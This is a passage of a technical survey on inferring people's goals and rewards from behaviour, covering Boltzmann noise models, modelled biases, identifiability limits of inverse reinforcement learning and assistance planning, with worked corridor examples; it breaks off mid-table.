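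A programmer would soon notice the duplicate in the corridor example. But a hand can reach a cup along thousands of nearly identical paths, and the choice of which paths to list can distort the result without anyone noticing, even though nothing about the person has changed. One remedy is to group similar actions and apply the formula to the groups, but someone then has to decide how similar actions must be to belong to the same group.

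### The corridor with the wrong β

Even when errors are independent, the observer has to know how common they are. The table uses the earlier corridor, with a switching probability ε of 0.1 and a person who steps towards their goal with probability 0.8. It shows the belief that the person's goal is the kit for three observers, each of which assumes a different reliability for the person.

| Step | Assumes 0.6 | Assumes 0.8 (correct) | Assumes 0.95 |
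|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2, right | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 3, left | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 4, right | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

An observer that assumes a reliability of 0.95 uses a β of about 1.47 instead of 0.69. After the step left, its belief in the kit is 0.31 instead of the correct 0.56, so it mistakes a slip for a change of mind. A helper that acted on this belief would put the kit down at step three and pick it up again at step four. Even after a longer run of steps to the right, one stray step would still lower the belief to 0.31.

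Assuming too little reliability makes the observer slow. At an assumed reliability of 0.6, the probability it assigns to the kit never rises above 0.83, however many steps the person takes to the right, so a helper that waits for 0.9 never acts. There is also no standard value to use, since the best-fitting β differed even between Baker and colleagues' own maze experiments.

### When the real goal is not on the list

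An observer can also estimate β while it watches, by treating it as another hidden quantity. This helps when the person has a goal the observer has not listed. Suppose someone has dropped a screw near the middle of the corridor and paces right, left, right, left, right, left to look for it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the observer assumes that the goal is fixed and is either the kit or the toolbox, and it gives β = 0.69 and β = 0 equal prior probability.

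At a β of 0.69, one step left and one step right together have a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under either goal, so three such pairs have a probability of 0.16³, or 0.004. At a β of 0, each step has a probability of 0.5, so the six steps have a probability of 0.016. The probability that β is 0 therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.79, and the observer should suspect that its model is wrong and stop relying on its guess about the goal. Allowing for goal changes with ε = 0.1 reduces the 0.79 to 0.75, because the observer can explain some of the pacing as changes of mind. If the person had instead walked six steps to the right, the probability that β is 0 would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.11.

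Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) use this idea to plan a robot's movements around people in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. When the estimate of β is low, the predictions spread out and the robot has reason to be more careful. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) address the same concern in learning from demonstrations and physical corrections in *Quantifying hypothesis space misspecification*. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) covers how to make such predictions quickly enough for a moving robot.

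The estimate of β is low only when behaviour fits none of the listed goals. Someone walking steadily left to open a window, an unlisted goal, still looks like someone fetching the toolbox, so the estimate stays high. A low estimate also doesn't identify the cause, which may be an unlisted goal, a bias that the model leaves out, or distraction. In any of these cases a helper could keep out of the way or ask, but it would need a better model to do more.

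### Putting the bias into the model

Evans and colleagues replaced some of the noise with a bias called hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 (3.44 against 3.23). The person therefore plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when day 30 comes. With the usual discount factor γ, each extra day multiplies the value by the same amount, so this reversal can't happen.

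The same thing can happen on a walk. Suppose Alice is three steps from a doughnut shop and five from a vegetarian café on the same route, and the two are worth 10 and 25 to her. At the start, their discounted values are 2.5 and 4.2, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the values are 10 and 8.3, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call such a person Naive, because she doesn't foresee the change. A Sophisticated person, whom they call Beth, foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

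Their observer infers the person's preferences, beliefs, noise, impatience and type together. In one test, the character ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's detour to get there. A model without the bias infers a preference for doughnuts and can explain the detour only as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54 per cent agreed, with a reported margin of 7 points either way. That range includes an even split, so the result only weakly supports the claim that people reason as the model does.

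Another of their experiments gives better support. They told 120 people that the character knew the area, and showed them earlier episodes in which it had preferred the café. The participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people, who weren't given this background, wrote their own explanations, and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked those explanations higher. Evans and colleagues again used human opinion as the standard in all these experiments, and they say that finding a better one should be a priority.

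### People who plan only so far

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) puts the randomness into planning instead of acting. The person being modelled searches for a plan until a randomly drawn search budget runs out, then heads towards the most promising point found. They search again when they reach the end of this partial plan or meet something unexpected. The observer runs a particle filter in which each particle is a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the person has reached the end of it, so it doesn't have to work out a complete policy for every goal in advance.

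One test of this method used a maze with three gems, locked doors and single-use keys. A player who doesn't look far enough ahead may use a key on the nearest door and never reach the gem. Eight people judged the player's goal at intervals along ten paths, six of which involved inefficient or failed plans. The method's inferences correlated at 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann observer. In one case, a player turned back to fetch a key needed for the blue gem. The judges soon switched to the blue gem, but the Boltzmann observer still gave the yellow one a higher probability, because it assumes random noise in actions, which makes it fairly likely that a player will undo a step for no reason.

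The scores against known goals are more mixed. Three quarters of the way along the maze paths, the new method ranked the right gem first in 74 per cent of cases. An ordinary Boltzmann observer did so in 33 per cent, which is chance, because its planner had not finished computing the action values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a Boltzmann observer that received the recorded paths beforehand, so that its planner could concentrate on the relevant states. It scored 80 per cent, and at the same stage it beat the new method in the other three test settings too. No observer could have this advantage in practice, but the comparison still suggests that much of the new method's lead comes from planning that takes less computation, and less of it from a better account of mistakes.

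They also tested the method on paths from five people, 30 from each. It ranked the right goal first in 79 per cent of the maze cases and in 73 per cent of cases in a task where people stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Because real people produced the paths, these figures are more useful to someone building a helper than agreement with onlookers. But the test didn't include a Boltzmann observer, so it doesn't show which assumption describes people better.

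### Learning the bias instead of naming it

A researcher who builds hyperbolic discounting or a search budget into a model has to know which weakness the person has, and a wrong choice can be harmful. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer looking for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that a student who is behind on a paper enjoys long nights of writing. A helper might then delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

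Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They replaced the planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy, and they trained it to reproduce the choices of simulated people with various biases. This can't work without further assumptions, as the next section explains, so they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They then either supplied the true rewards for some tasks, much as Reddy and colleagues did when learning beliefs about dynamics, or pushed the network towards near-optimal planning.

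Learning the bias gave better reward estimates than assuming the wrong one. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption about the person did better. This result comes from the neural planners of 2019, and a more accurate network could change it.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) falls between assuming one named bias and learning an arbitrary planner. It describes a person with several interpretable numbers, such as how flexible their decisions are, how much surprise they tolerate, and how optimistic their beliefs are. The researcher fixes some of these and estimates the rest from behaviour. A single β would not distinguish a rigid person from an over-optimistic one, although a helper might want to offer the first more options and the second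 better information.

### What a wrong model costs

Chan and colleagues measured the damage with simulated people, whose true rewards they knew. They altered the equation for action values to produce short-sightedness, optimism, an illusion of control and other biases. They scored each observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. This loss is especially large when an observer is confident in the wrong reward.

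An observer that assumed Boltzmann choice when the person had a systematic bias could incur a greater loss than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. A roughly correct model of the person was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than the Boltzmann observer. Even an observer that used the wrong formula for short-sightedness did better than one that left short-sightedness out.

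Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the observer models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their reward function was. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. With four possible reward functions, the observer's average log loss for the far-sighted driver was 1.383, which corresponds to a probability of 0.25 for the true one and is no better than a guess. For the short-sighted driver it was 0.690, which corresponds to a probability of 0.50.

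The corridor shows why noise can have the same benefit. A person who never makes a mistake walks straight to the kit whether the penalty per step is 1 or 0.5. A Boltzmann person with β = 0.69 steps the right way with probability 0.80 when the penalty is 1 and 0.67 when it is 0.5. An observer that knows β can therefore infer how much the person cares about saving effort from how often they slip. However, this requires a precise model of the mistakes, which the observer usually lacks.

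Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how the error in the inferred reward depends on the error in the model of the person. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and the assumed probability of the person's actions. Assuming a reliability of 0.95 in the corridor when the truth is 0.8 gives

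0.8 ln(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) ≈ 0.14.

Hong and colleagues first prove that if actions can vary continuously, then for any recording there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. In the proof, this person is unusually drawn to exactly the actions in the recording. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to have such quirks.

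Under a further condition, the average squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average divergence, where c measures how sharply the actions distinguish one reward from another, so halving the model's error halves this limit. The condition is roughly that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it doesn't become attractive again as that reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, so it isn't guaranteed even in ordinary tasks.

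The bounds can also be too loose to give any useful assurance about the inferred reward. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence in terms of the true and assumed discount factors (γ). With four actions, rewards no larger than 1, an assumed γ of 0.99 and a true γ of 0.9, the bound is 720.

Their experiments are more encouraging than this number. In three grid worlds and in the Lunar Lander game, small divergences went with small reward errors for several simulated biases. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved. The human data make this test valuable, but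 it was easy because the unknown reward was a single number and the researchers improved the model by mixing in a policy trained on the players themselves.

Chan and colleagues' warning and Hong and colleagues' reassurance are compatible. A strongly biased person can behave very differently from any Boltzmann model, and Hong and colleagues' limit on the error in the inferred reward grows with that difference, so it allows a large error for such a person. The studies also used different measures. Chan and colleagues used log loss, which penalises an observer for being sure of the wrong reward, whereas Hong and colleagues measured only how far a single best estimate was from the truth. False confidence matters a great deal for a helper, because it will act on a wrong guess if it is sure but might ask first if it is unsure.

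### People who are still learning

The models so far keep the person's bias fixed, but a new colleague makes different mistakes in the first week than in the tenth. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what they like. They begin with a weak assumption about the person's regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Regret may keep growing, but its average per choice must shrink towards zero.

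Under this assumption, an observer can guess that the person's last choice is the best option. If the person faces the same choice repeatedly and rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the limit on the person's regret by at most 1. But no method can guarantee good estimates of what the other options are worth. In the worst case, the observer's total error grows in proportion to the number of choices it watches.

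The result is better if the person makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that gradually become correct. The observer can then use how often the person picks each option to work out how much more they value one than another. With β = 1, someone who chooses tea 80 per cent of the time and coffee 20 per cent values tea about 1.4 units more than coffee. These results are theorems rather than findings from experiments with people, and the calculation requires the observer to know β. Without the Boltzmann assumption, the observer may learn only that the person likes tea best, which gives it no basis for choosing between coffee and soup if the tea runs out.

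## What behaviour alone cannot settle

The observers in the last section mostly went wrong because they had the wrong behavioural model. But even with the right model and unlimited data, several reward functions can explain a person's behaviour equally well, in which case the reward function is only partly identifiable. This happens because people can do the same thing for different reasons, as Skalse (2025) notes in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

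### Different rewards, same behaviour

The simplest case is a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so an observer that assumes optimal choice can never rule out that the person cares about nothing. Assuming Boltzmann choice leaves other ambiguities, but it does rule this one out for someone who keeps walking towards the kit, because a person with zero reward would step left as often as right.

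One of them is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Entering a state with a high potential now earns more, and leaving it earns less. In the sum of discounted rewards along a path, the extra terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy starts from s₀, so each policy's total changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

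Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, illustrate this with three states. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a person at a desk can walk to a workbench either directly or by way of a cupboard. The shaped reward in the table uses a potential of 40 for the cupboard and 0 for the desk and workbench.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
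| Desk to cupboard | 0 | 36 |
| Cupboard to bench | 10 | −30 |
| Desk straight to bench | 8 | 8 |
| Total by way of the cupboard, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total by way of the cupboard, γ = 0.95 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

Under the original reward, the person gets no reward for reaching the cupboard and likes arriving at the bench from there. Under the shaped reward, they strongly like reaching the cupboard and strongly dislike leaving it. Under both rewards, the detour is worth 9 and the direct route 8. With β = 1, the person therefore takes the detour with probability 0.73 in both cases, so watching more walks cannot show which reward they have.

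Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and redistribution. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose a drinks machine has one button and gives tea or coffee with equal probability. Someone who values tea at 10 and coffee at 0 presses the button as often as someone who values both at 5.

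With unlimited data and the correct β, γ and transition probabilities, a Boltzmann observer can narrow the possible reward functions down to ones that differ only by shaping and redistribution, which is enough to rank every policy as the person would. An observer that assumes optimal choice learns only which policies are best, and two people with the same best policies can rank all the others differently.

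### When the way of planning is unknown too

So far the observer has known how the person turns wants into actions. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without this knowledge. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns the person's reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases. A behavioural model is the observer's guess at the planner. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

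1. Watching a person, for however long, reveals at most their policy.
2. The policy comes from a planner and a reward function together, so every pair that produces it fits everything the observer could see.
3. For any reward function, some planner produces the policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
4. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits, so preferring simple explanations does not remove them.
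5. The observer therefore needs an assumption about the planner or the reward that it cannot get from behaviour.

Suppose the person in the corridor steps right, towards the kit, with probability 0.8. They may want the kit and usually step towards it, or they may want to avoid it but usually step the wrong way. Any sequence of steps is as likely under one explanation as under the other. For example, right, right, left has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under both. An observer that starts with odds of 99 to 1 for the first explanation therefore still has those odds after a million steps. This is similar to the earlier limit of 0.9 for a person who might have the ends reversed, but here even seeing the person pick up the kit wouldn't help, because that could be another mistake.

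Mindermann and Armstrong describe this reversed pair and three others that they call degenerate. The last column of the table shows what a helper might do if it believed each explanation.

| What the person wants | How they act on it | What a helper might do |
|---|---|---|
| The kit | Usually step towards it | Fetch the kit |
| To avoid the kit | Usually step the wrong way | Take the kit away |
| Nothing | Act the same whatever they want | Anything at all |
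| To do whatever they are doing | Perfectly | Leave them alone |
| Not to do whatever they are doing | Always choose the worst action | Stop them |

The fourth premise is the surprising one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Running a program for the sensible pair produces the person's policy, and a few more lines can turn this policy into the claim that the person wants to do whatever they are doing. The degenerate pair therefore needs a program at most slightly longer than the sensible one. It does not need a long list of everything the person has ever done, because it can reuse the shortest program that predicts them. The reversed pair needs only two added minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner.

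Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. For example, people offer more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include the size of each such effect. They present this as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support, and the problem with the reversed pair doesn't depend on it.

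The result on simplicity has a gap, because "about as simple" allows a fixed difference in program length. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a pair's probability, so a ten-bit difference would make one pair about 1,000 times as probable as the other. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language, and watching the person gives no reason to choose one language over another. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that the sensible pair would be the shortest in some languages.

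A helper that knew nothing about the planner could do great harm. Building on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong show that for any policy the helper follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour would give that policy a loss of at least half the largest possible.

### Ways out

Mindermann and Armstrong do not conclude that inferring what people want is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that people must therefore share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and aren't learned from observation. Some are weak enough that almost anyone would accept them. For example, the methods in the earlier sections never allow a negative β, which alone rules out a person who usually steps away from what they want.

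In other cases, people agree less about what counts as a mistake. In an experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational. Some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. An assumption that lets us infer what someone in a corridor wants may therefore not help us infer what someone wants from a choice like this.

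Watching the person in several environments reduces ordinary ambiguity. If a change to the building let the person stay at the cupboard, their behaviour there would soon distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. Watching them in more environments doesn't help with an unknown planner, though. If someone moves the kit to the left end, a person who wants it and a person who wants to avoid it but usually errs will both step left with probability 0.8.

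Watching the smoker from the last section in new situations may not show what he values either. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. Watching him in more situations would therefore seem to confirm that he values smoking. Most people would still hesitate to say so, but because of what they know about addiction rather than anything they saw Bob do.

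Asking the person does not avoid these problems, because an answer is also behaviour. Someone who always acted against their own wants could also misreport them. To learn from what people say, an observer must assume that they usually say what they want. This assumption is easier to accept than most assumptions about how people plan, and it makes a large difference. If people name their true goal 19 times in 20, one answer moves even odds to 19 to 1, which no number of steps could do. Steinhardt and Evans also discuss relying on choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. This too is a normative assumption, and they say it remains hard to turn into a practical and safe algorithm.

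### Why better prediction does not help

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes an "easy goal inference problem" in which an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

Christiano argues that a helper can do a task as well as a person by copying them, but to do better it has to know which of the person's actions are mistakes. Suppose three helpers all correctly predict that the person in the corridor steps right with probability 0.8. The first copies the person, mistakes included. The second treats the steps left as mistakes and always goes right, and the third treats the steps right as mistakes and always goes left. Their predictions are identical, so accuracy can't show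 which helper is best. Christiano therefore writes that the model of the person's mistakes "isn't an afterthought – it's the main affair". He doubts that a full description of people's errors would be any easier to write than a full description of their behaviour.

This last claim is a judgement about difficulty, not a proof. Christiano accepts that the problem is manageable in narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their mistakes is roughly right. He gives the example of driving from one place to another, as opposed to designing a city or running a company. Fetching a first-aid kit is closer to driving, so the helper can safely assume that people mostly walk towards what they want and can ignore Mindermann and Armstrong's absurd explanations.

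Christiano also thinks that progress in cognitive science may show that the question has no well-defined answer. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is goal-directed. They criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which rates behaviour as more goal-directed the better one can predict it by assuming it optimises a given utility function.

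Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples are weaker than others. In one, a mouse wanders through a maze that contains no cheese, so random walking fits the goal of finding cheese as well as any other behaviour. But as they note, this mouse scores zero on the measure. In another, every path leads into a black hole, so the mouse's movements can't show whether it wanted to end up there. This is a real limit for any observer, who likewise can't learn which door someone prefers by watching them leave a building that has only one.

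Their question about how finely to describe a goal matters most for a helper. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The person in the corridor would take the same walk whether they wanted the kit, a plaster from it, or anything that stops the bleeding. The helper can sometimes tell these goals apart by changing the situation, for example by offering a loose plaster. Some finer distinction will always remain, but the helper needs to settle only the distinctions that affect what it could do. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion therefore doesn't seem to justify giving up on inferring goals, although it is a good reason not to treat any list of goals as complete.

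### How wrong a model can be

A helper that accepts some normative assumptions still has to choose a behavioural model, and the model will be at least slightly wrong. In 2023, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors are harmless when data are unlimited. Let f be the model the helper assumes and g the one the person follows. If the person's true reward is R, the helper sees the policy g(R) and infers some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate also require that the helper would infer an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that f can produce every policy g might produce.

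They use two standards of equivalence. Two rewards meet the weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one if they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors three common models tolerate. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes the person maximises their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
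|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann choice | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

Suppose a person values a screwdriver at 10, pliers at 9 and a hammer at 0 for some job. They reach for the screwdriver 80 per cent of the time and for each of the others 10 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann observer correctly infers that the screwdriver is best, but wrongly infers that the pliers and the hammer are equally good. This error matters only when the screwdriver is missing and the observer has to choose between the other two. The Boltzmann model gets even the best option wrong when the person most often chooses something else, as with Bob if he doesn't value smoking.

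With unlimited data and no fixed scale for the reward, an observer who assumes the wrong β gets only the reward's scale wrong. For example, someone who steps towards the kit with probability 0.8 could have a β of 0.69 and lose 1 for each step, or a β of 1.39 and lose 0.5. A wrong β misled the observers in the corridor in the last section because they had a short list of rewards with a fixed loss per step, so they couldn't adjust the scale to compensate.

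None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor γ. Suppose the person at the desk has the original reward and a γ of 0.95, so they take the detour, which is worth 9.5 to them. An observer that assumes optimal choice and a γ of 0.9 can infer the shaped reward, because at 0.9 that reward also makes the detour better than the direct route. But at the person's actual γ, the detour is worth only 7.5 under the shaped reward, less than the direct route, so a helper that planned with this reward and the correct γ would send the person straight to the bench.

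Errors in the transition probabilities can have the same effect. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery floor, where someone who tries to step right is equally likely to land on each of three squares, the one to the right and the two diagonal ones next to it. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these squares, and another gives −1 for the square to the right and 3 and 1 for the diagonal ones. Both average 1, so a person on the slippery floor behaves the same way under either. On a dry floor, where they always land on the square to the right, the first function rewards the step and the second penalises it.

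Skalse and Abate (2024) show that an observer who is slightly wrong about the discount factor γ or the transition probabilities may infer a reward function that ranks policies very differently from the true one. In 2023, they had presumed that the rankings would be similar. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, for the same ranking, to 1, for the opposite ranking. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart. However small the observer's error, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, so in the worst case it may be no better than a random guess.

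However, the worst case can be very unlikely. If the observer assumes a γ of 0.9 and the true value is 0.901, shaping makes the direct route look better only if the cupboard's potential is above 1,010. The person would then gain more than 900 by reaching the cupboard and lose about 1,000 by leaving it, in a task where the original rewards are no larger than 10. Few observers would take such a reward seriously, but the theorem covers every possible reward function, including this one. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid the problem, but the restricted set must still contain the true one. Shaping does not mislead the observer in the corridor because that observer considers only two reward functions.

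Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour. Suppose the person in the corridor barely cares about the kit and loses only 0.001 with every step until they reach it. With β at 0.69, they step towards it with probability 0.5003. If they cared just as little about the toolbox instead, they would step towards the kit with probability 0.4997. The two rewards rank the ends in opposite orders, but an observer would need millions of steps to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate don't find this example very worrying in itself, since few people's rewards are so close to zero. But they show that setting a minimum size for the reward doesn't remove the problem, because shaping can make a reward function large without making the person care more about either end.

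This explains much of why Hong and colleagues' results in the last section were more reassuring. They measured the squared difference between the true and inferred rewards, which is tiny for these two rewards even though their rankings are opposite. Both measures omit something a helper needs to know. The squared difference can be small even when a preference is reversed, while Skalse and Abate's distance is the same for a reversed preference whether the person cares a great deal or hardly at all.

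### Long plans seen through short records

Steinhardt and Evans describe errors that are more likely in practice than inferring an enormous reward for reaching a cupboard. One comes from misjudging what the person can do. If the observer wrongly thinks that someone can reach the top shelf, it may infer that they dislike what is on it.

Deciding what counts as an action also involves an assumption about the person's mind. In one example, someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If software labels the blow as an action, the observer will treat it as evidence of what the pilot values, even though a video can't show whether the pilot chose to hit back.

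Long-term plans cause a different problem, because the model that best predicts someone's behaviour can be the wrong one. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer that assumes they like boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. An observer that understands the plan but gets a few details wrong could score lower. If a shortcut to the goal appears, however, the first observer will wrongly expect the person to go on with the boring task. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to predictions that depend closely on the reward, such as what the person does on day 100.

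An observer may never see the end of a long plan. Internet services have short records of many people but rarely follow one person through a whole plan, and even their long records leave out most of what happens offline. A log may show that a student read course notes every day, but not the exam or the job that followed. Short records of different people are also hard to combine. If one worker is sorting parts and another is packing boxes, they may have different goals or be at different stages of the same job.

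A late action can also undo what an observer seemed to have learned. Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone who put off a tedious task until the last of nine days. After six days, an observer that assumed optimal choice with random noise was very confident that the person didn't care about finishing. When the person did the task, the observer's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the observer now explained all nine days as noise.

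### Which ambiguities matter to a helper

How accurate the inferred reward needs to be depends on its use. Skalse points out that a machine that only imitates someone doesn't need their true reward, as long as the inferred one improves the imitation. Similarly, a robot that only has to keep out of the way can predict the person's next step equally well whether they want the kit or want to avoid it but usually choose the wrong action. A robot that might fetch the kit for them has to assume one or the other.

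The helper can choose between fetching the kit and fetching the toolbox without knowing the scale of the reward, but needs the scale to weigh the person's wants against something else, such as the inconvenience of interrupting another colleague. Behaviour that reveals only how the person ranks the options does not show how much they would give up to get the kit sooner.

Shaping is harmless as long as γ and the transition probabilities stay the same. Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that a reward with the right ranking in one environment also works from any new starting point, so the observer can use the shaped reward even if the person begins at the cupboard. But suppose someone puts a chair by the cupboard, so the person can now stay there instead of walking on. The observer has never seen anyone stay and might give staying a reward of 0. If so, going to the cupboard and staying there is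 worth 36 under the shaped reward, far more than going to the bench, but worth nothing under the original reward.

A helper can cause such a change by having abilities that the person lacks. If it can only press the button on the drinks machine, it doesn't need to know whether the person values tea at 10 and coffee at 0, or both at 5. But a helper that can open the machine and take out a particular drink does need to know, and it can't find out from any number of button presses.

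## Choosing how to help before the goal is certain

A helper that waits until it is sure of a person's goal may be too late to help. It usually has to act while several goals are still plausible, so it has to weigh how likely each goal is against how bad a mistake would be.

### The helper's planning problem

The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) from the first section can describe this choice. The helper can see part of the state, such as the positions of the person and the objects, but not the person's goal. The person's actions serve as observations. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) call this model a hidden-goal MDP in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In their version, the person chooses a goal at the start and keeps it, the person and the helper take turns, and the helper may choose not to act on its turn. The helper has the same reward function as the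 person.

If the helper knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP with the person as part of the environment. To predict the result of an action, it would simulate the action and then the person's likely response. A hidden-goal MDP with eight possible goals is a set of eight such MDPs, and the helper doesn't know which one it is in. It updates its belief about which one using the formulas from the earlier sections. The model assumes the person's policy is fixed, so it leaves out people who teach the helper or adapt to it.

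The exact solution gives a value V(s,b) to every combination of a visible situation s and a belief b:

V(s,b) = max [ Σ b(g) R(s,u,g) + γ Σ P(a,s′|s,b,u) V(s′,b′) ].

The maximum is over the helper's actions u. The first sum averages the immediate reward over the goals g. The second sum covers everything the person might do next, where a is the person's action, s′ is the resulting situation and b′ is the helper's belief after seeing both.

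This solution takes a lot of computation. In one of Fern and colleagues' test problems, the helper has 5 actions and the person has 9, so each round of turns multiplies the number of possible histories by up to 45. Ten rounds can give about 3 × 10¹⁶ histories. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether some plan reaches a given reward is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time. The result holds even if every action has a certain outcome, because the person's choices are still unpredictable. However, the cases in the proof are unusual, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. In a corridor or a kitchen, people often reveal their goals early, so methods that need less computation may be good enough.

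### Fetch or ask

Suppose the helper in the corridor can fetch the first-aid kit or the toolbox. Fetching the right item is worth 10 and fetching the wrong one −10. The helper can also ask which item the person wants, which costs 2, and then fetch correctly, for a total of 8. If the helper's belief that the person wants the kit is p, fetching the kit is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

After two steps right, the filter with ε = 0.1 gave a belief of 0.92. Fetching the kit is then worth about 8.4, so the helper should fetch it without asking. The step left lowered the belief to 0.56, which makes fetching worth only 1.2, while asking is still worth 8. Fetching and asking are equally good at a belief of 0.9, so the helper should ask unless one goal has a probability above 0.9.

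The helper could also watch for another step. Suppose the delay reduces the reward by 1, and the person has taken only one step right, so the belief is 0.80. The next step also goes right with probability 0.64, which would raise the belief to 0.92 and make fetching worth 8.4. A step left would lower the belief to 0.42, and the helper should then ask, which is worth 8. The average is 8.25, or 7.25 after subtracting the delay, so asking at once is better because it is worth 8. If the delay reduced the reward by less than 0.25, watching first would be better. The exact solution makes this comparison over many more steps.

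A helper that is overconfident about the person's goal fetches instead of asking. The table compares two helpers watching a person who steps towards their goal with probability 0.8. One correctly assumes this probability and the other assumes 0.95. Each row shows what each helper would choose if it had to fetch or ask at that point.

| Step | Correct belief in the kit | Best choice | Overconfident belief in the kit | Overconfident choice |
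|---|---|---|---|---|
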